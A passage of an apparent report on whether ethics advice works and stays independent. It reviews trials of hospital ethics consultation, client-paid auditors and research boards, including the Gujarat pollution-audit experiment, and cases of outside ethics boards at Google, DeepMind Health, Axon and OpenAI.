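| Who qualified | Conflict present or imminent | Five days in intensive care | Staff had requested a consultation |
| Died: consultation v usual care | 63% v 58% | 32% v 25% | 79% v 72% |
| Hospital days: consultation v usual care | 8.7 v 11.6 (patients who died) | 23 v 21 (patients who died) | 25 v 70 (all patients, median) |
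| Ventilator days: consultation v usual care | 6.5 v 8.2 (patients who died) | 14.6 v 13.7 (patients who died) | Not reported |

Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the trials, although slightly more patients died in the consultation group each time. Even a real increase wouldn't prove harm, since some patients may have died sooner because doctors stopped treatment those patients didn't want.

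The trials conflict on length of stay. The two that found shorter stays enrolled patients whose care was already in dispute, or nearly so, whereas many of the San Francisco patients may have had no dispute for a consultant to resolve. This is a plausible explanation, but the San Francisco trial may also have been too small to detect a difference.

### What the reviews concluded

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found four randomized trials of ethics consultation, with 1,165 patients in all. Its review, *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), examined whether consultation eases people's uncertainty about decisions, reduces moral distress (what staff feel when something stops them from giving the care they think is right), involves patients more or improves their quality of life. None of the trials measured any of these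 outcomes directly. The reviewers couldn't determine with certainty whether consultation works, and they rated the little evidence they had as "very low certainty".

"Very low" is the bottom of four grades in GRADE, a standard system for rating medical evidence. It means the true effect is probably quite different from the estimate, so whether consultation works is still an open question. Reviewers start evidence from randomized trials at the top grade and lower it for problems such as weak design, few patients or an outcome that only stands in for the one of interest. The evidence from the Taipei trial was graded very low because the trial had only 62 patients in one hospital, everyone knew who was getting a consultation, and the reviewers had to use agreement about the patient's care as a substitute for people's uncertainty.

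An earlier review of 16 studies was more favourable. It found that consultation led to consensus more often and to shorter stays in intensive care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical ethics consultations significantly reduce ICU length of stay*. Cochrane's reviewers included only controlled studies, which probably explains much of the difference.

Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, also included studies with no comparison group. From more than 56,000 search results they kept 48 studies, 27 of them American. Of these, 31 reported on the quality of the service, 23 on its process and 19 on clinical matters, and many covered more than one. The studies differed in what a consultation consisted of, who carried it out and what counted as success. Few used validated measures, which have been tested to check that they measure what they are supposed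 to. One study counted increased knowledge as a form of satisfaction. Bell and colleagues want the field to agree on a core set of outcomes so that researchers can compare their results.

Leslie and colleagues counted almost 25,000 articles on clinical ethics consultation, but very few deal with measuring its quality. Quality is hard to measure partly because consultation has many components. In *Do we understand the intervention?* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), several of the Cochrane reviewers contrast it with an insulin injection, which clinicians can standardize and whose mechanism they know. They found that ethicists were very confident that consultation works but gave little explanation of how.

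### Studies since then

*The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 randomized trials of ways to involve patients and families in decisions. It included the two American ethics trials, but most of the others tested brochures, apps, family meetings and the like. Among patients who died, those in the intervention groups had slightly shorter stays in intensive care. The difference was 0.15 of a standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues think may be too little to matter in practice. They found no improvement in the quality of decisions or communication, or in families' anxiety and depression.

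*Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients* (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium in which psychologists coached doctors instead of sending in a consultant. Ten departments started the four-month programme in random order. The trial was mainly about patients whom at least two doctors or nurses thought were getting excessive treatment. It needed 605 of these patients but could analyse only 83, and the reported confidence interval is implausibly narrow for so few people. Across all 6,614 patients, doctors wrote new orders against resuscitation and intubation for 3.4% with coaching and 1.9% without. The coaching probably changed what doctors did, although the researchers added this wider analysis only after recruitment had fallen short. Staff ratings of the hospital's ethical climate didn't change.

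A Swedish trial found nearly the reverse. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomized nine hospital wards, five of which held monthly discussions of difficult cases. Among the 58 staff who completed every questionnaire, those on the discussion wards rated the ethical climate higher, but moral distress did not differ significantly. The analysis seems to treat the 58 staff as individually randomized, although only the wards were, which would overstate the certainty of the climate result.

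Since 2013, a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, has required an ethics consultation before doctors withdraw life support from any patient. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 1,150 such patients in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*. Among those with neurological conditions, average time on a ventilator fell from 22 days in 2013–2014 to 15 in 2018–2020. But every patient had a consultation, so the study had no comparison group without one. The wait between admission to intensive care and the consultation also fell by five days, so part of the drop in ventilator time may reflect the hospital becoming quicker at a step it had made compulsory.

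The most favourable results come from *The VALUE Study* (Masilla, Corsano and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 28 staff at the Gemelli hospital in Rome who had used its ethics service in the previous two years. The interviewees agreed that the service had a good effect on care, and many said that it helped them talk to families or made difficult decisions less lonely. The study had no comparison group and included no patients or relatives, and the university section that supplies the consultants helped design and run it.

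### Outcomes that suit the hospital

The improvement researchers have most often shown from ethics consultation is fewer days of treatment for dying patients, which also saves money. AHRQ's *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients* reports costs from six of the seven hospitals in the 2003 trial. Treating a patient who died cost an average of $24,938 in the consultation group and $30,184 in the other group. The researchers estimated that a hospital with 40 intensive care beds would save $157,380.

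Consultation reduced "nonbeneficial" treatment, defined as life support for patients who didn't leave hospital alive. Nobody could have known at the time which patients those would be. The definition also leaves out what the patient wanted. If a dying woman asked to stay on a ventilator for two more days so that her son could fly home, those days would count as nonbeneficial.

Suppose one consultant helps families work out what the patient would have chosen, while another wears them down until they agree to stop treatment. Both would shorten stays, so both would look successful in a trial like Schneiderman's. Families in that trial said they hadn't felt coerced. But the shorter stays can't show that the consultants were independent of their hospitals, because the best advice for the patient would usually also have saved the hospital money. A test of independence needs cases in which good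 advice costs the hospital money, such as when a patient is well enough to leave but has no safe home to go to, and the ethicist thinks the patient should stay.

Satisfaction scores have a similar flaw, because they often come from the people who asked for the consultation. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor may be pleased only because the consultant adopted the doctor's own suggestion, and that a family may be unhappy with an excellent consultation because it didn't get what it wanted. Cochrane found figures on satisfaction with care in only one trial. In that trial, 86% of staff gave one of the top two scores with consultation and 81% without. Among patients and their representatives, 75% did so with consultation and 84% without. Neither difference was significant, but a hospital that surveyed only its staff would have missed the lower scores from patients and their representatives.

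In Ghent, the coached doctors who answered a survey gave the programme 8.69 out of 10, but nurses' views were more mixed (Piers, Dillen and colleagues, 2025, *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*). Some nurses said the doctors had become better at including them, while others were frustrated when they flagged a patient and nothing seemed to happen. By the end, nurses rated their own involvement in decisions about dying patients lower than doctors did, a gap that didn't exist at the start. Although their own interviews were very positive, Masilla and colleagues say staff satisfaction shouldn't be the main test of a service, especially when the consultant and the staff disagree.

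A better outcome to measure would be whether patients got the treatment they wanted. Bell and colleagues come close to this when they say that a result is easier to defend if it fits the patient's enduring values. But those values often go unrecorded. In Kaohsiung, only 4% of the patients had an advance directive and 22% had expressed any wishes about the end of life. Researchers could ask relatives, but relatives may remember the patient's wishes differently once a decision has been made.

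Ellen Fox, who ran the national surveys of American ethics services, thinks services can describe some of their contributions without rigorous outcome studies. In *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent*, she says they can show progress by measuring how well they follow good practice, such as keeping proper records. This is sensible advice for a small hospital, though fewer hospitals formally evaluate their services than in 2000. These measurements would show whether consultants work as their profession recommends, which may or may not help patients.

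### A trial of ethics advice to companies

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of ethics advice to companies, but the hospital trials suggest how to design one. Suppose a public fund offers outside ethics advisers to companies that are about to introduce AI tools for hiring, lending or customer service. It would have to include more than the developers of the largest models, because there are too few of them. Each company enters five planned products and files a description of each, including its main features and launch date. Half the companies, chosen at random, then get an adviser, and the rest use their usual internal review. Assigning products separately would work less well, because engineers could apply the advice on one product to another.

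A year later, assessors who don't know which companies had an adviser would check every product against a list of serious problems that the researchers fixed in advance. The list might include much higher error rates for women than for men, or no way for a rejected applicant to appeal. The main outcome would be the share of all products that are in use and have at least one serious problem. Products that a company abandoned would count as problem-free, because leaving them out would repeat the difficulty of comparing only patients who died. The researchers would also record delays and dropped features, because these show that the company gave something up.

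Suppose 40% of products have a serious problem without advice and 25% with it. About 150 unrelated products in each group would be enough, by the same calculation as for the certification trial. But products from one company tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. With five products per company and a modest resemblance (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the trial would need about 210 products in each group, or 84 companies in all.

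Companies that don't stick to their assigned group would be a bigger problem. In Schneiderman's trial, 76% of the consultation group and 28% of the usual-care group had a consultation. If companies behaved the same way, the expected gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about seven, and the trial would need roughly 370 companies. Recruitment could also fall short. The Ghent researchers found so few patients partly because staff feared that flagging a patient would look like blaming the doctor, and employees may be just as reluctant to report a colleague's product.

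It would be far easier to count how many of an adviser's recommendations the company adopted. Chen and colleagues did something like this in Taipei. They counted a consensus in the consultation group whenever people followed one of the consultant's suggested options, but in the usual-care group only when the family and staff agreed on a plan. By these definitions, 85% of the consultation group and 24% of the usual-care group reached a consensus, but a family that gave in to the consultant's suggestion could count as a success.

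An adviser can also raise the adoption rate by asking for less. The ethicist who reviewed the companion chatbot for elderly people considered recommending a delay but settled for monitoring. If the company agreed to monitor, her adoption rate would be 100%. If she had also recommended the delay and the company had refused, the rate would have been 50%, although her advice would have been better. Some companies would also adopt a recommendation because they had already planned to do the same thing.

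Researchers could detect that last problem using the descriptions that companies filed at the start. To detect the others, a panel could rate how much each recommendation would protect users and how much it would cost the company, without knowing whether the company had accepted it. The researchers could also add a third group of companies that choose and pay for their own advisers, and check whether those advisers recommend changes that cost the company less.

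## Whether advisers can be independent of whoever pays them

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran a comparison close to that last one, but with pollution auditors instead of ethicists. Auditors whom factories chose and paid regularly hid pollution, while auditors working on different terms told the truth much more often. Hospital ethicists and research ethics boards do work closer to ethics advice, but the evidence on their independence is weaker.

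### Ethicists on the hospital payroll

Hospital ethicists usually depend for their income on the institution whose decisions they comment on. In late 2020, Wasserman and colleagues surveyed 133 American ethics consultants about their jobs and pay. The 46 full-time ethicists who reported their salary earned about $136,000 a year on average. A few had part of their time bought out from another job, received a retainer or charged by the hour, and one charged $325 per consultation. About a quarter did the work unpaid.

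Working unpaid doesn't make a consultant independent. Of the 23 respondents with a medical degree, 13 were unpaid for their ethics work, compared with 7 of the 53 with a non-clinical doctorate. Doctors who volunteer often earn their main salary at the same hospital, so if they anger its managers, they could lose far more than a consulting fee. About one in seven respondents worked in both ethics and administration, and some of them may have had to advise on their own department's policies.

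An ethics service also depends on the goodwill of executives, because the Joint Commission's rule doesn't require a hospital to pay anyone for it. One doctor told the researchers that hospitals have no outside financial incentive to run a working ethics committee, and that this clearly affects executives' interest in funding one. The respondents came mainly from a mailing list of about 1,000 people and were probably more academic than most consultants, so ethicists in small hospitals may be in an even weaker position.

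Yarmolinsky's *Ethics for Ethicists* (2016) discusses the professional code's rule on conflicts of interest and calls the hospital's own role "the elephant in the room". Her example is an intensive care director under pressure to shorten stays when a patient would do better by staying longer. Withdrawing from a case, one of the code's remedies, helps when a consultant has a personal tie to one patient, but it does little good when the conflict is with the hospital, because any colleague who takes over probably works there too. Yarmolinsky therefore wants ASBH to write guidance for hospital administrators as well as for consultants.

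Wasserman and colleagues asked about pay and roles, but not whether hospitals had pressed consultants to change their advice or dismissed them for it. In the closest case, a psychiatric hospital dissolved a volunteer board on which Elliott served after arguments over placebo trials. That board reviewed research, not patient care, and one case can't show how often this happens. Consultants who expect trouble may also soften their advice early, so the hospital never needs to dismiss them.

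Biotechnology companies have hired ethicists too. In 1998 Geron, a Californian company funding research on human embryonic stem cells, appointed an ethics advisory board. The board's members published their reasoning the following year, so outsiders could at least criticize it. In 2002 a task force of bioethicists proposed guidelines for private-sector consulting that covered pay and disclosure. Such rules can help the public learn that a company paid for an opinion, but they don't prevent the company from selecting favorable opinions.

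### Research ethics boards that charge for reviews

Most research on people in the United States can't begin until a research ethics board approves it. Ethics advisers lack this power. Many universities and hospitals run their own boards, but researchers and companies can also pay an independent board, which belongs to no institution that conducts or sponsors research.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested three independent boards under cover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address. They forged a medical licence for the company's researcher and wrote a plan to test a device meant to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk products.

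One board voted unanimously to approve the trial. Its members asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, but they didn't ask for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. They also accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, which they could have checked in a public database. According to the minutes, they thought it was "probably very safe". A member of another board later called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

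Two of the three boards turned away a paying client, so commercial review doesn't always end in approval. The test can't show how common careless reviews are, because the investigators chose boards with relatively light paperwork. They also tested no university boards for comparison. But sponsors can shop around, as Elliott pointed out. If one board in three were as lax as the one that gave approval, a sponsor that could try three at random would get approval from at least one about 70% of the time.

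The investigators also created a fake board, advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the federal health department. A real company sent them a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The advertisements called the board "HHS approved", using the department's initials, although officials said they don't check whether registrations are true. The department also approved the fake device company's application to become eligible for federal research money. Staff at one board that rejected the device told the investigators that this approval had made the company look credible.

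ProPublica reported that Coast IRB, in Colorado, was the board that approved the device. Coast said it had thought the system well protected by "the professional credentials of the distinguished men and women" on its board. According to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*, the FDA then sent a warning letter listing five serious violations, and Coast suspended new approvals. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast announced it would close once other boards had taken over its trials.

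Coast's closure suggests that a commercial reviewer can't easily survive public exposure. But exposing Coast took an undercover investigation, and by then it had reviewed trials for major drug companies. Companies that want quick approvals have little reason to complain about a board that grants them.

### What has changed since the undercover test

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that the share of drug research in FDA records reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have reduced reviews by universities and hospitals at the end of that period. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021.

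Independent boards are attractive partly because they are fast. Four of them told GAO that a first review took about a week, while three boards inside institutions reported averages of three to eight weeks. Independent boards meet more often and can pay their members, so they may be faster without being less careful. Most of the experts GAO interviewed still worried that the pursuit of profit or speed could distract boards from the risks to patients.

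Several independent boards try to separate reviews from sales. Some don't let members own shares in the company, and some prevent investors from seeing which studies are under review. These rules protect members from pressure by the sales department, but the company still needs clients and may lose them if its board often refuses or delays trials. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

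University boards also have conflicts of interest, because their institutions earn money from research. GAO cites a survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict of interest had voted on the research in question. To avoid such conflicts, four of the five institutional boards in GAO's sample barred people who raise research funding from membership.

Accreditation hasn't settled whether commercial reviews are good. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs says it has accredited all the major independent boards. It compares a board's written policies with its own standards, then sends peers to interview staff. Some experts and officials pointed out that it doesn't audit meetings or decisions, and federal officials said there was no evidence that accreditation improves quality. A board with excellent procedures could still believe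 a false claim that the FDA had cleared a device.

Government inspections are rare. Each year from 2010 to 2021, the FDA inspected about 13% of the organizations that run boards. The health department's oversight office inspected fewer than 1%, and completed its first routine inspection of an independent board only in 2022. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all its inspections. The comparison is rough because the FDA chooses whom to inspect partly based on complaints and earlier findings. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure this.

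### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on client-pays auditing comes from factories, because pollution is easier to measure. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the formal rules were strict. The state certified auditors and reviewed their certification every two years, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose it. Audit teams needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

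*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left the audit system unchanged for 240 plants, chosen at random, and made four changes for the other 233:

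1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this type, so they had no clients among them to please.
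4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants audited under the old system, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors' readings against independent measurements. The clearest results were for particulates, the fine matter in factory smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

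| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, as reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, as measured by the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

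Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. These firms had the same state certification at both kinds of plant but reported differently when the terms of the work changed, which suggests that certification alone does not make advisers honest.

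Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

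The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained over the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to punish it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

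### Which changes made auditors honest

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But when the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped relative to the other plants, which suggests that the bonus helped. Repeat checks may have helped too, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their plants.

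Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Checks alone would do little if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors. Plants that still chose their auditors could shop for a favourable report, even if the money came from a central pool. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the researchers would have needed more plants to test it.

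The higher fee probably made honest work affordable rather than rewarding it, while the checks made dishonest work risky. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 more than skipping them. An auditor who had previously measured nothing would have earned less by switching to honest work, at least in the first year.

The whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had estimated benefits of $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

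### Factory inspections for big brands

Large clothing and electronics brands face a similar problem when they inspect their suppliers' factories. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which one large auditing company checked working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. The auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

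This study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody assigned the payer at random, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. Nobody repeated the inspections either, so a short list of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a safe factory. But the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat result, and the study covers 66 countries. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. Consultancies that sell both ethics advice and audits have reason to worry about the same leniency.

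The finding that better-trained auditors seem to notice more gives some support to the case for building a profession. But competence and independence need separate protection, because teaching an auditor to spot child labour doesn't change who decides whether to hire her again.

A brand that pays for a supplier's inspection has its own interests, but it also has a reason to want to know about problems, because a scandal at the supplier can damage its reputation. Some buyers of AI are in a similar position. A hospital considering diagnostic software needs to know whether the software misses cancers, so an assessor working for the hospital has less reason to hide faults than one working for the developer. Having the buyer pay doesn't help people whose interests differ from the buyer's, such as job applicants when the buyer is an employer.

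### What could work for ethics advice

Random assignment and central payment don't require anyone to agree on the right answer, so both could work for ethics advice. The company with the companion chatbot for elderly people chose one of five sympathetic ethicists from a pool of twenty. A lottery would have given it a one-in-four chance of getting one of those five. If a central fund had paid the adviser a fixed fee, the company couldn't have punished a harsh report by withholding next year's work, and she wouldn't have faced an expected loss of £36,000. She might still have thought the data ambiguous, but she would have had no financial reason to think so.

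Repeat checks would be harder to adapt, because honest ethicists can disagree about the same file. A bonus for agreeing with the second ethicist would reward advisers for guessing what a typical colleague would say. An adviser who reported a problem that others had missed would lose the bonus.

A second reviewer could still check the parts of a report that have right answers. In the chatbot case, a reviewer with the same trial data could see that the heaviest users were phoning their families less, and check whether the adviser had reported it. The reviewer could also check whether the adviser had spoken to any elderly users. This would catch omissions without penalizing the adviser for her opinion on the launch.

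Even under the old system, the law specified what Gujarat's auditors had to measure, and their reports went to the regulator as well as the plant. Ethics advisers usually have neither safeguard, so even an independently paid adviser could spend her time on privacy settings if the company asked about nothing else. A central fund would therefore have to set some of the questions itself and send the answers to someone who could act on them.

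Companies would also need a reason to take part. Plants in Gujarat had to submit audits by law, but about 30% of those in the study didn't in a given year. If an ethics scheme were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would probably stay out.

Random assignment works best when advisers are interchangeable, and people who advise on a complicated AI system are less interchangeable than people who measure pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. But auditors who returned to the same factory reported fewer violations, so a fixed term followed by a change of adviser seems a reasonable compromise.

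A bias towards the payer can be detected even when nobody knows which advice is right. Suppose several hospitals collected 200 past disputes over whether to discharge a patient, and randomly assigned half to the ethicists of the hospital involved and half to ethicists employed elsewhere. Both groups would get the same information about local services and wouldn't learn what had happened to the patients. Any single disagreement could be honest. But if the hospitals' own ethicists recommended discharge in 60% of their cases and the outsiders in 40%, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the hospitals would have good reason to suspect that employment was affecting the advice.

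## What happened when AI companies appointed outside ethics boards

Nobody has run that kind of test on the outside boards that AI companies appoint. But several of these boards ended in public disputes, and members, reporters and the companies have described what happened. Their accounts largely answer the four questions that help identify ethics-washing: what the board could see, whether it could publish, whether a decision changed, and what the company told the public.

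### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented it as an addition to Google's internal process for applying its AI principles. Time reported that Google wanted the eight members to advise on ethical questions about products such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023).

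Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, from its AI ethics council. They objected to her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council wasn't the "right forum" for the work, Mobile World Live reported. Google then said the council couldn't function as the company had wanted.

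The council ended before it could give any advice, so its access and its right to publish never mattered. The only decision that changed was Google's decision to have a council, and employees changed it. Google can replace an outside adviser much more easily than thousands of engineers.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In February 2016, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health business and appointed nine unpaid outside reviewers. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested kidney damage. The app didn't use AI at the time. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. Wagner later cited this transfer in his criticism of the company.

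The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusually good terms, which it set out in its first annual report (2017). Its members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They chose what to investigate and could spend £50,000 a year of the company's money on a secretariat and any experts they wanted, without asking for approval. They read the hospital contracts in full, including passages omitted from the public versions. The company's only condition was that they publish a report every year.

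The panel used this freedom to hire a security firm, which spent two weeks examining the app and the data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten of them minor and one moderate. Doctors recommended by the medical royal colleges assessed whether the projects were likely to help patients. The panel also commissioned a lawyer to examine the Royal Free transfer. He concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law during testing was the hospital's responsibility.

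DeepMind Health's review panel had excellent access, but on the question that had made DeepMind Health controversial, it mostly told the public that the matter was outside its remit. It had no authority to review the hospital, the Royal Free, and said it wouldn't comment further. The day before the panel's report came out, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law. The panel's lawyer and the regulator agreed about who was responsible.

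Some things did change over the following year. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that the company had published its contracts with two more hospital trusts, as the reviewers had recommended, and had set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers. The panel thought public engagement had improved more than any other area. The panel was perhaps too generous about security, because it wrote that the company had dealt with the weaknesses, while the company said in its reply that it still planned to make several of the fixes.

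DeepMind Health had made promises that went beyond the law, such as never connecting patient data to Google accounts or services. In 2018, its independent reviewers asked "could this all be ended?" if Google's parent company, Alphabet, or a new chief executive wanted to break those promises. Their most important advice was that the company find a way to make its commitments last. King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges make us better".

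Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team was joining Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a spokesperson said the panel had overseen a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. This was a reasonable argument for a different panel, but it didn't explain why patients should have no panel in the meantime.

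Some reviewers may have been less satisfied than their reports suggest. The first report describes "almost unfettered access", but Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports that members questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. The panel's terms also became slightly tighter in 2018, when DeepMind gained the final say over new reviewers and the panel agreed to give five working days' notice before publishing anything except the annual report. The reviewers also proposed that each of them receive £6,157 a year because their workload had grown. Each change was defensible, but together they gave the company more influence over the panel.

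### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police officers wear. Its first ethics board consisted of about a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They met formally twice a year and stayed in touch between meetings. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did the board's research and drafted its reports.

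Axon's ethics board had its best-known success in 2019, when it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras and the company agreed. With face recognition, an officer's camera could have identified people who were just walking past. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the concern was that nobody could introduce the technology responsibly.

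The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other effects. Axon withdrew a software tool for collecting data from social media and supported laws to control automatic licence plate readers. Board members could see what Axon was considering as well as what it sold, and could warn the public and legislators about it. The members had reason to present their years on the board as worthwhile, but they were resigning in protest and had no reason to flatter the company. Axon also rejected their advice at times, but the statement doesn't describe those occasions.

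A dispute over drones that carry Tasers ended the board. For more than a year, the board had been considering a plan for these drones. Axon wanted to start with a small pilot, in which police would use such a drone only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

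On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, along with cameras that could stream live video. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first, and its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without doing so.

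Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project. *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (MPR News, 2022) reports that Smith had told the Associated Press the idea needed to be part of the public conversation about school safety. Axon gave much the same explanation when it announced the pause, according to *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (Government Fleet, 2022). But Axon could have had that conversation by letting the board finish its report.

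The resignations and the publicity they attracted seem to have achieved what the vote had not. But the members who left could not use that pressure again, and they no longer had an inside view of the company. In January 2023 several of them published a report calling for safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone used force. That April Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and the military. By September Axon had no Taser drone for sale, but a spokesperson told The Markup that it was still researching the idea.

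The Markup also found that Axon appeared to have removed the board's recommendations and reports from its website. A successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, began work in September 2022. It has a smaller task than the first board, advising on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls it independent, although an Axon executive vice-president leads it. A year after the council began work, Axon's website had no public reports from it or copy of its operating principles, and the company didn't let journalists interview its members. Outsiders therefore have much less information for judging the council than they had for the first board.

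Axon's decision on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith described the trial as early-stage research, not a product launch. Friedman told the Associated Press he was concerned that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

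The trial doesn't prove that Axon was insincere when it accepted the first board's advice. Face recognition improved a great deal in those six years, and advice based on a technology's faults can go out of date. But someone independent should have checked whether the reasons for the ban still applied. The first board could have done so in a public report.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts on mental health and technology in October 2025, though its page lists only six. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. The council will meet regularly, but the page doesn't mention any right to publish, and OpenAI still makes the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Some of the experts had already helped the company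 choose which parental controls to build first, and their comments affected the wording of the message parents receive when a teenager may be in distress.

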